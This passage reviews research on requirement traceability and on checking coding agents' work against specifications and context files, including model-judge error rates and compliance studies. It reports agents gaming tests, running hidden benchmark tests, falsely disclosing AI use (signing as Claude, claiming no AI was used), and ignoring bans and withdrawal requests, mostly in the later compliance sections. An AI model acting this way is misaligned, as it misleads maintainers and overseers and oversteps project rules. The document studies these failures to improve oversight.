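| One agent | Recall-seeking | 17.8% | 80.9% | 5.6 | 19 |
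| Debate | Recall-seeking | 24.5% | 71.0% | 4.1 | 29 |

With the same prompt, the methods are closer than the emphasised figures suggest. Banerjee and colleagues also report F2, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. With the recall-seeking prompt, retrieval scores 46.6%, the single agent 46.3% and debate 49.5%. With the conservative prompt, debate leads retrieval by a wider margin, 50.8% to 41.5%. Debate beats retrieval with either prompt, but reading the whole repository doesn't obviously beat retrieval when both are told to look for more links.

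Finding more of the true links means reviewing many more false ones. In the three emphasised configurations, retrieval returns 961 links across the three systems, of which 401 are true, and misses 586. Debate returns 3,062, of which 682 are true, and misses 305. The single agent returns 4,759, of which 788 are true, and misses 199. If a reviewer needs one minute per link, which is only a guess, checking them all takes about 16 hours for retrieval, 51 for debate and 79 for the single agent. Using the single agent's list instead of debate's means reading 1,697 more links for a net gain of 106 true ones, or about sixteen extra links for each true one gained. That isn't worth the time if the team wants a general map of the system, but it may be if one overlooked file could let a medical device give the wrong dose.

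A reviewer checking one change usually cares about one requirement at a time. For each requirement, the single agent proposes about 19 files on average, debate about 12 and retrieval about 4. Nineteen files is a tolerable amount to read for a requirement that matters. Missing links are harder to deal with because the reviewer can't tell that they are missing, and even the single agent with the recall-seeking prompt leaves out about a fifth of the correct links.

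These results come from a version of GPT-5 released in August 2025, and current models would probably do better. The systems are also small, with 116 to 226 code files each, and all are written in Java. Each method except retrieval sends the entire codebase to the model again for every requirement, which quickly gets expensive, and many commercial codebases are too large to send at all. None of the methods lets the model open files and follow calls from one to the next, as a coding agent does. That seems a natural way to find a file like AuthDAO, so an agent may well recover more than these methods did.

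### Links built into the code

Schlathölter objects that all recovery methods repair links after they have broken and can only offer guesses for a person to confirm. ReqToCode instead puts the links into the code when somebody writes it. A comment with the requirement's number does this too, but it is only text. If someone misspells the number or deletes the requirement, the comment stays and causes no error.

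ReqToCode replaces the comment with a code element that the compiler checks. A generator reads the official list of requirements and produces one element, called a Traceable, for each requirement, with its title, status and version. The shop's generator might produce one named `CART_DELETION`, which the developer or the agent then refers to in the clean-up job and in its test. A misspelled name stops the program from compiling. A tool can also list every place that refers to the requirement, without guessing from similar wording.

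When the shop withdraws the requirement, the generator first marks the Traceable as deprecated, and developers see a warning wherever the code refers to it. After a grace period, the generator removes the Traceable. Any code that still refers to it then fails to compile, and somebody has to update or remove that code. The grace period gives a team time to respond, but it depends on a requirements tool that records these stages and a programming language that supports deprecation warnings. Without them, the generator removes the Traceable immediately.

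The evidence for this design is much weaker than the evidence on recovery. Schlathölter supports it with an argument and a generic worked example, not with measurements from a real project. Compilers already reject references to things that no longer exist, so no experiment is needed to show that a reference to a deleted requirement will break the build. Researchers still need to test whether developers and agents put references in all the right places, because nothing forces them to. If an agent refers to `CART_DELETION` in the clean-up job but not in the code that records a customer's last change, the program still compiles, but the list of links is incomplete. The program also compiles if somebody later moves the deletion code to another file and leaves the reference behind.

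Banerjee and colleagues measured precision and recall against links that people had already established, and nobody seems to have done the same for links that agents write as they work. Until someone does, it would make sense to use built-in links as the main record and occasionally do a recovery run to find files missing from it. If the run links a requirement to a file that contains no reference, that link would be worth reviewing.

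### When the link holds but the requirement has changed

Even with a complete and correct set of links, a reviewer learns only where to look. Markus Eisele gives an example in the notes to an October 2026 podcast episode, also titled *Spec-Driven Development*. While working on a shopping cart policy with IBM's coding assistant Bob, Eisele changed a period in the design from 30 days to 90, but the code stayed at 30. The old tests still passed, and every requirement number still connected the design to the code and the tests.

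Each of those checks worked as designed. The tests confirmed that the code matched the old period, and the links remained intact because they depended on the requirement's number, which hadn't changed. But no check compared the new decision with the tests' assertions, the lines that specify what result a test expects. A report showing that every requirement has linked code and a passing test would have shown no problem, and the shop would have gone on applying the old period.

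Compiler-checked links would have the same weakness. `CART_DELETION` keeps its name when its period changes, so the program still compiles. ReqToCode also compares the date a requirement last changed with the date the code referring to it last changed, and flags any requirement that is newer than its code. This would probably have caught Eisele's change, provided that the 90 days had reached the official list of requirements and not just a design document. But if a developer tidied up the clean-up job the day after the change and left the 30 in place, the code would be newer than the requirement and the date comparison would not flag it.

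A more dependable link would record which version of the requirement somebody last compared with the code and the test. Traceables already carry a version, so a tool could mark a link as unreviewed whenever the version changes and keep the mark until somebody compares them again. Tidying the code wouldn't clear the mark. However, correcting a spelling mistake in the requirement would also mark the link as unreviewed, and reviewers who see many such marks may start to clear them without checking the links.

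## Building a check for an agent's changes

A mark on a trace link can show that somebody needs to compare a requirement with the code again, but it doesn't make the comparison. A team can make it in four main ways. It can run tests, which execute the software and compare the result with an expected one. It can turn a rule from the document into a program that inspects the code, or the commands the agent runs, for violations. It can also ask a model judge or a person. The first two are executable checks, programs that test whether a change satisfies a requirement.

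| Checker | Statements it suits | Example | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Behaviour with a definite expected result | The job deletes a cart that is 720 hours old | Nobody tested the case that goes wrong |
| Executable check made from the document | Fixed rules about code, files or commands | "Money is always BigDecimal, never double" | The program enforces a misreading of the rule |
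| Model judge | Rules whose terms need interpretation | Every operation that changes data leaves an audit record | The judge reports a fault that isn't there or overlooks a real one |
| Human reviewer | Cases the document doesn't settle | What happens to a cart after a merge | There are too many changes to read carefully |

Many style rules need no new check, because linters and formatters (programs that check or correct how code is written) already cover them. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) recommends leaving such rules to these tools instead of repeating them in AGENTS.md, where they take up space in every session. Recommendations make poor checks, because a program that fails every departure from a recommendation would turn it into a requirement. For the benchmark in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a model turned 823 mandatory project rules into checks,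 but the 166 rules labelled "should" got none.

People are best placed to notice what nobody has written down. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes changes that follow the prompt and pass the tests but break a business rule that only a specialist recognises. It proposes recording the rule with the example that exposed it, so that the repository can reject the same mistake next time. But people's attention is limited. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers in which teams that used AI heavily spent 91% more time reviewing each proposed change.

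### What a passing test leaves open

Suppose the shop tests its clean-up job with a 10-day-old cart and a 90-day-old cart. A correct 30-day job keeps the first and deletes the second, but so does a faulty 60-day job. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) calls a patch, or proposed code change, plausible if it passes a particular set of tests. A correct patch must behave as intended in every situation the software is meant to handle.

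*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. The task was to make a database filter reject any value other than true or false. The agent added a line that rejected values outside the pair `(True, False)` and wrote a test for it. But Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the filter still accepted 1 and the patch failed the official test.

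Even a relevant test can pass for the wrong reason. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to make an explicit "flush" operation work, which should write out data the program is holding in memory. If the agent instead makes every ordinary write flush its data, the test detects a flush and passes, even though the explicit operation still doesn't work.

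The widely used benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses tests to check whether agents' patches resolve real GitHub issues. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), stronger tests rejected 19.71% of the patches that had passed, and the top score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. Some of the rejected patches may be correct, since stronger tests can also require behaviour not described in the issue. Agents' own test runs are unreliable too. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which an agent had got a test to pass. In 52% of them, the agent had run the file or module that held the benchmark's hidden tests, yet 28% of the patches from those runs failed them.

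A team can have a model write more tests, but those may be wrong too. Guo and colleagues kept a generated test only if it failed on the code before the agent's change, so that a later pass would reflect something the agent had done. Rejecting a patch that still failed such a test was right 82% of the time, while accepting one that passed was right only 30% of the time. About 70% of the patches that changed any code were defective, so if the tested patches were typical, a pass left the chance of a defect about the same and a failure raised it only to 82%.

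### Turning a context file into checks

Tests suit the cart requirement, but much of a context file concerns how the agent works and how the code is organised. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that turns such a file into executable checks.

ContextCov first splits the file into separate statements and stores each one with the headings above it, because the headings limit where the statement applies. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests. A language model rewrites each statement as a sentence that makes sense alone. When somebody edits one section of the file, the tool has to regenerate only that section's checks.

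A model then assigns each statement to one of four types of check. Process checks cover rules about commands, such as a ban on `npm run compile`. Source checks look for patterns in the code. Architectural checks examine which parts of the program depend on which others, and can detect a user interface that reads directly from the database. In the fourth type, a model judges whether the change follows design principles that need interpretation, such as a rule in Microsoft's VS Code project against directly changing another component's stored settings.

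Next, a coding agent writes a Python program for each statement of the first three types. For each statement of the fourth type, it writes instructions for the judge. The agent tries each program on samples from the repository and revises any that seem to report false violations. The tool also confirms that each program runs. It saves all the checks in a file, where developers can read, edit or disable them.

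While the coding agent works, ContextCov places a small program in front of commands such as `npm`. If the agent tries to run `npm run compile`, the program blocks the command and returns a message with the rule and an alternative. For source code, the message gives the file and line of the violation. The agent can then correct its work before it finishes. The judge only issues warnings, because its verdicts are less certain.

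Sharma chose to interpret ambiguous statements strictly. For example, "Use pnpm" becomes a rule that blocks three competing package managers everywhere, even if the developer meant only one folder. Sharma accepts more false rejections to get fewer false acceptances, reasoning that developers can correct an overly strict rule once they see it block something. A check made from an out-of-date statement will be just as strict.

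### ContextCov's results and who checked the checks

Sharma tested the tool on 300 tasks from 12 Python repositories, with GPT-5.2 as the coding model. In the first group of runs, the model had only the text of AGENTS.md. In the second, called reflection, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised each patch against that text. In the third, ContextCov's checks provided the feedback. The model had up to five rounds to correct each patch in the second and third groups. Sharma measured compliance as the share of final patches without a reported violation.

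| Feedback to the agent | Patches without a reported violation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the text | 201 of 300 (67.0%) | 53.0% |
| Reflection | 151 of 300 (50.3%) | 52.3% |
| ContextCov | 265 of 300 (88.3%) | 57.3% |

The compliance figures favour ContextCov because the same checks gave the agent its feedback and scored the result. The figures show that an agent can usually satisfy a check after getting feedback from it, but not that 88.3% of the patches followed the document.

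The reflection figure is doubtful for another reason. Sharma reports 151 clean patches and an average of 1.01 violations for reflection under the executable checks, and the same two numbers under the critic. Two scorers that different would rarely give identical results on both measures, so the 50.3% may be the critic's score, in which case it isn't comparable with the other two. The share of tasks solved is a fairer comparison because it comes from the benchmark's own tests, which weren't used in the feedback. ContextCov's lead there is small but statistically significant.

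Sharma evaluated the checks only indirectly, by running them over the existing code in the 12 repositories. They reported 5,435 possible violations, and people reviewed a random sample of 384. The reviewers confirmed 82.8%, so about one report in six was wrong. This method can't reveal violations that the checks missed, and a check that never reports anything wouldn't appear in the sample. A language model had written the 12 AGENTS.md files from the projects' documentation and settings. Developers' own files are messier, and checks generated from them may be less accurate.

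A better approach is to test each check on known cases before using it. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns users' corrections into lasting rules. It generates three to nine cases for each check, including some that comply with the rule, some that violate it and some to which it doesn't apply. If the system can't validate a check, it keeps the rule as guidance for the agent. For the BigDecimal rule, the cases might be a price stored as a BigDecimal, a price stored as a double, and a temperature stored as a double. A check that bans every double would wrongly flag the temperature.

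The third kind of case also affects how a team counts results. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, each check first looks for code that the rule covers and records "inapplicable" if it finds none. Without this step, an agent that never handled money would be counted as following the BigDecimal rule.

A model that misreads a rule may well write cases that fit its misreading. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex translated programming problems into formal specifications, which a computer can check, and then judged its own translations. It accepted 49 of 191 wrong translations and rejected 26 of 336 right ones. A person should therefore at least read the cases, which are usually shorter and plainer than the check itself.

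Running a check on even one known violation can reveal that the check is useless. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) found that the tests for 533 pairs of programs in a study of model judges contained assertions but never ran them. Every program that loaded therefore passed, including 252 faulty ones.

### How often model judges are wrong

In an earlier study by the same researchers, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) showed three models short programming tasks with correct solutions and asked whether each solution met its requirement. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, GPT-4o recognised 52.4% of the correct programs. When the prompt also asked it to explain and fix any fault, it recognised only 11.0%. The drop was smaller for Gemini 2.0 Flash (59.1% to 53.0%)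 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (78.0% to 67.0%). But every program was correct, so a model that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

The second study, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), paired the correct solutions to over 700 tasks with faulty ones to measure both false rejections and false acceptances. Its five judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1. When the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix, GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval rose from 26.2% to 73.2%, while its false acceptance rate fell from 2.4% to zero. Across all models and problem sets, by Farrag's averages, false rejection rose from 41.9% to 60.7% and false acceptance fell from 11.5% to 7.9%.

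In nearly half of the explanations for false rejections, the judge claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would trigger it. Another 14.1% cited a requirement that wasn't in the task. Jin and Chen tried to catch such cases with a filter that runs both the original program and the judge's proposed fix. If both pass the tests and behave identically, or if the fix breaks something, the filter overturns the rejection. On HumanEval, the filter cut the false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on average, but it needs tests, which a team reviewing new behaviour may not have yet.

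These judges are now old. Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models, mostly small and fast ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. With the original programs and scoring, false rejection averaged 14.9% for a verdict alone and 20.3% with an explanation and fix, about a third of the earlier rates. Many of those rejections were right. Farrag found 79 programs that were labeled correct but fail on valid inputs. After the labels were corrected, false rejection was 3.7% for a verdict alone and 5.9% with an explanation and fix. These figures may be slightly low, since Farrag looked for hidden defects mainly in programs that the judges had rejected.

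So the effect Jin and Chen found still exists but is now small, and the extra output is useful. When the judges correctly rejected a faulty program, their fix passed the task's tests 93.1% of the time. For 100 programs, 10 of them faulty, asking for explanations and fixes would add about two false rejections and yield about nine working repairs.

The order of the verdict and the explanation also matters. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanation could only justify a decision the model had already given. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 models review 114 matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. For three models that tended to reject too many designs, asking for the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. Telling them to reason step by step after the verdict didn't help. Asking the same model five times and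 taking the majority verdict didn't help either, because the model gave the same verdict all five times on over 90% of items.

All of these studies used fairly short, self-contained code. Shen and colleagues tested Claude models as judges in a harder case, using 90 agent-written Django patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. After stronger tests and a later review of the labels, 55 counted as wrong and 35 as correct. Across three models and three effort settings, the judges accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% at its lowest effort setting and 45% at high effort.

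| Study | Code under review | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, five older models | Short programs | 11.5%, or 7.9% with explanation and fix | 41.9%, or 60.7% with explanation and fix |
| Farrag, six models from 2026 | Short programs, corrected labels | 1.0%, or 0.8% with explanation and fix | 3.7%, or 5.9% with explanation and fix |
| Mahmud, 12 models of various ages | Hardware designs | 0% to 26% | 2% to 59% |
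| Shen and colleagues, three models from 2026 | Patches that had passed a benchmark's tests | 45% to 78% | 6% to 20% |

The gap between about 1% and at least 45% probably has more to do with the faulty code than with the judges, since both of the studies that used only 2026 models included Claude Haiku 5.5. Most of Farrag's faulty programs contained planted errors, whereas Shen and colleagues chose patches whose faults had already escaped one set of tests. Mahmud tested judges on both kinds of fault in the same 42 designs, and they missed 9 of 504 planted faults but 28 of 504 that models had introduced while writing the code. A team that tests its judge on planted errors will therefore probably overestimate how well it detects natural ones.

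However, Shen and colleagues' figure may also be too pessimistic. A model that reviewed the labels classified the tested behaviour as clearly required by the issue for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, and as not required for 32. Some of the false acceptances may therefore reflect correct readings of the issue. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that makes a tool for reviewing agents' code, although weak results for AI reviewers are unlikely to help sell such a tool.

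*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared model judges with the majority view of three people. The judges agreed strongly with that majority on narrow questions, such as which files an agent had read, but less on whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking everything it did through a long log. This favours giving a judge one requirement at a time, with the relevant code, rather than asking whether a change follows the whole document.

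None of these studies measured human reviewers' error rates on the same changes, so it is unclear how much better a person would do.

### What the error rates mean for a team

Even a fairly accurate checker can raise mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that agents make 1,000 changes, 50 of which violate a requirement, and a checker catches 80% of violations but wrongly flags 10% of sound changes. It catches 40 violations and misses 10. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound changes, so only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct.

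If the agents improve and the checker stays the same, a smaller share of its flags will be right:

| Violations in 1,000 changes | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80 | 67% |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 47% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% |

In the last row, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each flag works for almost 18 hours to find eight violations. In the original example, 30% of flags are correct, and catching more violations would do little to raise that share. If the checker caught all 50 violations but still flagged 10% of sound changes, only 34% of its flags would be correct. Flagging 1% of sound changes instead of 10% would raise the share from 30% to 81%.

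For a team with 50 violations in 1,000 changes, a check with Farrag's corrected rates for judges that explain and fix would catch nearly all the violations and raise about 56 false alarms. At the rates Shen and colleagues found for Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort, it would catch about 26 and raise about 54 false alarms. ContextCov's 82.8% also depends on how common violations are. Sharma measured it on existing code written without these checks. If an agent already follows most of the rules, a larger share of the reports on its new code will be wrong.

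A team can also run the checker only where violations are likely. Suppose all 50 violations are among the 200 changes to code that has a trace link to the requirement. If the checker examines only those 200, it still catches 40 violations but raises just 15 false alarms, so 73% of its flags are right. This depends on the links being complete, because the checker skips changes to unlinked code.

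## How often agents follow the document

The value of a checker depends on how often agents break the rules it checks. In 2026, several research teams measured compliance, the share of applicable cases in which an agent meets a requirement. Their figures range from 0% to 96%, partly because of real differences between rules and agents and partly because of how the teams measured compliance.

### Compliance in real projects

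The largest study of ordinary projects is *Do They Do as They Are Told?* by Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026). They collected 621 versions of context files from 268 public repositories, along with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. They matched each commit to the version of the file in force at the time, then checked whether it followed the instructions.

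Most instructions dropped out before any checking took place:

| Instructions that | Number left |
|---|---|
| a language model extracted from the files | 14,902 |
| are also explicit, not just implied | 10,324 |
| also describe something an agent can do | 8,726 |
| also leave evidence in the changed files | 6,552 |
| also got an accepted checking script | 4,123 |
| also met at least one relevant commit | 2,053 |

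The fourth step excludes instructions like "run the linter" because the finished files don't show whether the agent followed them. The results therefore cover only about one instruction in seven, and very few instructions about how the agent should do its work.

To check the rest, a model wrote ten candidate scripts for each instruction, along with ten pairs of invented commits. In each pair, one commit followed the instruction and the other broke it. Voria and colleagues accepted a script if it judged at least two of the ten pairs correctly and a second script largely agreed with it. They then ran the accepted script on every real commit that touched a relevant type of file.

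Average compliance across the 2,053 instructions was 59.8%, but agents followed most instructions either always or never. They followed 54.4% in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some.

This split is partly due to small samples. The median instruction had three relevant commits, and about a quarter had only one, so their follow rate could only be 0% or 100%. An agent that follows a rule 80% of the time will still pass three out of three checks about half the time. However, the split barely weakened when Voria and colleagues kept only instructions with at least five relevant commits, and 86.2% of those were still always or never followed.

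The scripts are a bigger concern. One of the researchers read a sample of 94 accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) matched their instruction. The most common fault was to treat an example as the rule. Given an instruction to name tests after the feature, "as in `test_cart.py`", such a script might require a file with exactly that name and fail almost every commit. Other scripts were too lenient, and 62.3% of all accepted scripts passed a commit that contained nothing relevant to check. The researchers tried to exclude such commits but filtered only by file type, so a rule about one Python file could still "pass" on a change to another.

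Voria and colleagues call their non-compliance figure a lower bound because of the lenient scripts, but admit they can't tell which way the errors lean overall. Both kinds of error push an instruction's score towards 0% or 100%, so they may also have exaggerated the split. In principle, faulty scripts could account for most of the instructions that agents "never" followed, since about 29% of the sampled scripts were faulty and 37.3% of instructions scored zero. The scripts for those instructions are worth rereading before concluding that agents ignore more than a third of what people write.

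Compliance differed modestly between types of instruction and between agents. Agents followed instructions about implementation details (63.6%) more often than instructions about testing (49.2%), the only gap between categories that remained when the researchers required more commits per instruction. Copilot's compliance was 66.0%, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Its lead over Claude Code also remained under the stricter requirement, but the agents worked in different projects under different instructions, so this doesn't show that Copilot itself is more compliant.

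### Complying without reading

Voria and colleagues did not observe how agents behave without a given instruction. If a file includes an instruction to use camelCase names in a JavaScript project, an agent would probably have used them anyway, but the researchers count this as compliance.

The experiment in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* helps separate the two. Its benchmark, SWE-CC, combines 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the 823 project rules from the contributor documentation of the 12 projects. For each task, agents had to fix an issue, prepare the commits and write the text of a pull request, which is a request that the project accept the change. The researchers tested four models, mostly small and fast ones, in two harnesses.

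In the first condition, the agent received a link to the contributor documentation and was told to consult it before starting. Agents tried to open it in only 28.9% of runs and retrieved any of the rules' text in 12.6%, partly because of limits on output length and errors in handling the response. They still complied with about 57% of the applicable rules. In the second condition, the agent was told to read a single local file containing all the rules. Agents opened the file in 91.6% of runs, and compliance rose by almost nine percentage points.

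The effect of reading the rules is clearest for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In one harness, it obtained the text of the rules in only 0.4% of runs but complied with 53.9% of the applicable rules, so almost none of that compliance can have come from the documentation. When it opened the local file in every run, compliance rose to 65.3%, but it still broke about 35% of the rules with the full text in its context.

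The effect of reading depended heavily on the kind of rule. These are average figures for the harness OpenHands:

| Kind of rule | Agent has to find the rules | Rules in a local file |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Tests and test style | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Git and commit conventions | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Pull request and release information | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Use of AI in contributions | 20.6% | 30.7% |

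Models already write code in the usual style, so the style rules added little. Commit conventions are more arbitrary. For example, Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask forbids one. An agent can't guess which rule applies, but it can easily comply once it knows. Agents mostly broke the rules about AI use, however, even when the text was available to them.

The checks in SWE-CC contain errors. Two reviewers accepted 87.2% of a sample of 150 checks, and the researchers classify 64% of all the checks as approximations of the rule. But the same checks scored both conditions, so the errors affect the measured change in compliance less than the measured level.

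*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper contrast between kinds of rule. Three small models were given 121 tasks from six Python projects, with no guidance beyond what the repositories already contained. The models met 88% to 96% of the norms about software behavior, such as keeping existing interfaces compatible, but only 25% to 34% of the norms about everything else a contribution should include, such as tests, documentation and changelog entries. In one task, a model added an option to Jinja, a tool for generating web pages, along with tests and documentation. Its contribution passed all 171 functional checks but lacked the changelog entry that Jinja's contribution guide requires.

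The researchers' tool, RepoNorm, searches a repository for such norms and collects them in files for the agent. With these files, compliance with the contribution norms rose from 33.8% to 49.2% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, from 32.2% to 43.4% for Qwen 3.5 Flash, and from 25.3% to 33.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Compliance with the behavioural norms hardly changed. General documentation of the code, generated by another tool, didn't consistently improve compliance with either kind of norm.

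RepoNorm's files fully covered only 35 of the 160 scored norms and partly covered another 28. The files may therefore have contained no instructions on many of the norms that agents broke, so the remaining failures are not necessarily disobedience.

### Reading a rule and breaking it anyway

Some open-source projects have rules for AI agents. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested whether coding agents follow four kinds of rules: bans on AI contributions, requirements to disclose AI use, required checks before submission, and steps reserved for a person. Their benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, has 106 issues from 49 repositories. They tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and with GPT-5.5, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

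In tasks where the harness did not load the rule automatically, the agents opened the relevant file in only 12 of 347 runs. Those runs produced 248 violations, 242 of them in runs where the agent never opened the file.

The researchers then quoted the rule word for word in AGENTS.md. Separately, for runs in which an agent had broken a rule, they sent the agent one message naming the rule and asking it to correct its work. The table gives the range across the four agents.

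| Rule | Unaided | Rule quoted in AGENTS.md | Violations corrected after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't contribute AI-generated work | 0% | 0% to 10% | 0% to 23% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17% to 40% | 20% to 77% | 55% to 97% |
| Run the required checks | 4% to 92% | 8% to 92% | 90% to 100% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0% | Not measured | 0% to 33% |

Quoting the rule made disclosure much more common for three of the four agents but didn't make them run the required checks more often. Only feedback did that, although the paper's abstract says reminders, quotes and feedback can all solve both problems. Feedback worked very well, even for GPT-5.3-Codex, which ran the required checks in 4% of its unaided runs and in all 27 runs that received feedback.

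Some disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, and some agents ticked a box stating that nobody had used AI. A check that only tests whether a disclosure is present would accept the false signatures.

Bans had almost no effect. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 runs in which the researchers quoted the ban and asked it to withdraw. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that add a step to their work but not ones that undo it. The data fit this, but before feedback, agents may have ignored the ban because the user had asked them to fix the issue, so obeying the ban meant disobeying the user. The contributions also never left the test environment, and an agent might reasonably think that preparing a change is different from submitting it. Neither point explains why agents kept their work when the feedback message told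 them to withdraw it. The samples are small, with about 30 runs per agent for most rules and only 9 or 10 for the rules that reserve a step for a person.

The right remedy for a violation depends on its cause. *ANCHOR* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, uses a model to sort each failure by cause, including whether the agent never noticed the constraint, misunderstood it, or understood it but gave it up for another goal. A team can move an unnoticed rule into a file that the harness always loads, or reword a misunderstood one. If the agent understands the rule and breaks it anyway, the team needs a check outside the agent, such as one that blocks the change. But the causes can be hard to tell apart. Sharma notes that agents often imitate nearby code even when it conflicts with the documented standard, and the result looks the same as if the agent had never seen the standard.

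Loading can also fail in less obvious ways. *Cortex* (2026) describes how a team using Claude Code can attach a rule to certain files, so that it enters the context only when the agent reads one of them or the user's request names one. This saves space but works badly for some rules. If a team attaches the rule "add an entry for every change" to the changelog, an agent that forgets the changelog won't open it and so won't receive the rule.

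Once a rule is in the file, its position may matter less. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the instruction within it, and whether a second file contradicted it. According to *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), none of the three had a statistically significant effect across 1,650 sessions.

### Why some studies report high compliance and others low

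Much of the disagreement between studies disappears when the results are laid out by rule, delivery and scoring:

| Study | Rules | How they reached the agent | How researchers scored them | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Behaviour of the software | Agent had to find them | Automated checks of the result | 88% to 96% |
| He and colleagues | Tests, documentation, changelog and style | Agent had to find them | Automated checks of the result | 25% to 34% |
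| *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* | All kinds of contributor rules | Link to the documentation | Programs that read the result and the log | About 57% |
| *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* | The same rules | Local file | The same programs | About 66% |
| Voria and colleagues | Instructions that leave evidence in files | Context file | Generated scripts that read the commit | 59.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Rules about AI contributions | Agent had to find them | Automatic checks and a model judge that read the log | 0% to 92% |

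High compliance figures mostly come from rules that match what the model would do anyway. *Harness-IF* (2026) accounts for this by labelling whether each rule agrees with the agent's unprompted behaviour, goes against it, or does neither. Rules that go against it are the better test of whether an agent follows a document.

The measured rate also depends on what researchers examine. In SWE-CC, 50.3% of the violations in runs that solved the task happened while the agent was working, for instance when it committed its changes without first running the tests. Researchers who read only the finished commit can't detect these violations. A check may also give a good score to behaviour it helped to produce, as ContextCov's checks did.

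Average compliance is also much higher than the share of changes that follow every rule. If ten rules apply to a change and the agent follows each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all ten in only about 35% of changes. Without He and colleagues' tool, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 65.6% of their norms on average, but only 4 of its 121 solutions passed the functional tests and met every applicable norm. With the tool, 10 did. *OctoBench* (2026), which scores 217 tasks against 7,098 checklist items, also found a systematic gap between solving a task and following the instructions that come with it.

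A team that wants to know how much correction its agents' work will need should count the changes that break at least one rule. To find out which rules need attention, it should measure compliance with each rule separately.

### Following a document and benefiting from it

An agent can follow a document without doing its task any better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats evidence that an agent followed a file as proof only that the instructions reached the agent. Judging whether they helped requires measuring task success and cost.

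Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, measured both. They gave four agents 300 established tasks from popular Python projects, with and without a model-written context file. They also built a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had committed their own context files. The agents attempted these tasks with no file, the developers' file or a model-written one.

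The agents used the context files. They ran uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Projects that mention uv are more likely to need it, which may account for some of the difference. But when agents did the same tasks with and without a context file, they also ran more tests, read more files and used more of the project's own tools when they had one.

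This extra work didn't make them noticeably more successful. Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the established tasks and by 2% on the new ones, while developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Generated files raised the cost by 20% and 23% on the two sets of tasks, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%. Many context files included an overview of the codebase, but agents with context files took no fewer steps to reach the files they needed to change.

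Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result from 288 runs on 17 tasks in three Python projects. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without a context file and 55.6% with one. Codex solved 58.8% without and 56.9% with. Letting the agent look up information in a set of topic files didn't help either. Khatri examined failures that came close to passing and found that the agents had lacked implementation skill rather than facts about the project. In one, the task required code that refreshed a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure.

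Khatri's experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues used more tasks, so their result is better evidence that general-purpose context files do little to improve task success. Both studies used only Python, which models handle well, and a file might help more with an obscure language or unusual tools.

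*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* cites another study of these files, in which randomly chosen rules did about as well as rules selected by people. The only rules in that study that improved performance on their own were explicit prohibitions.

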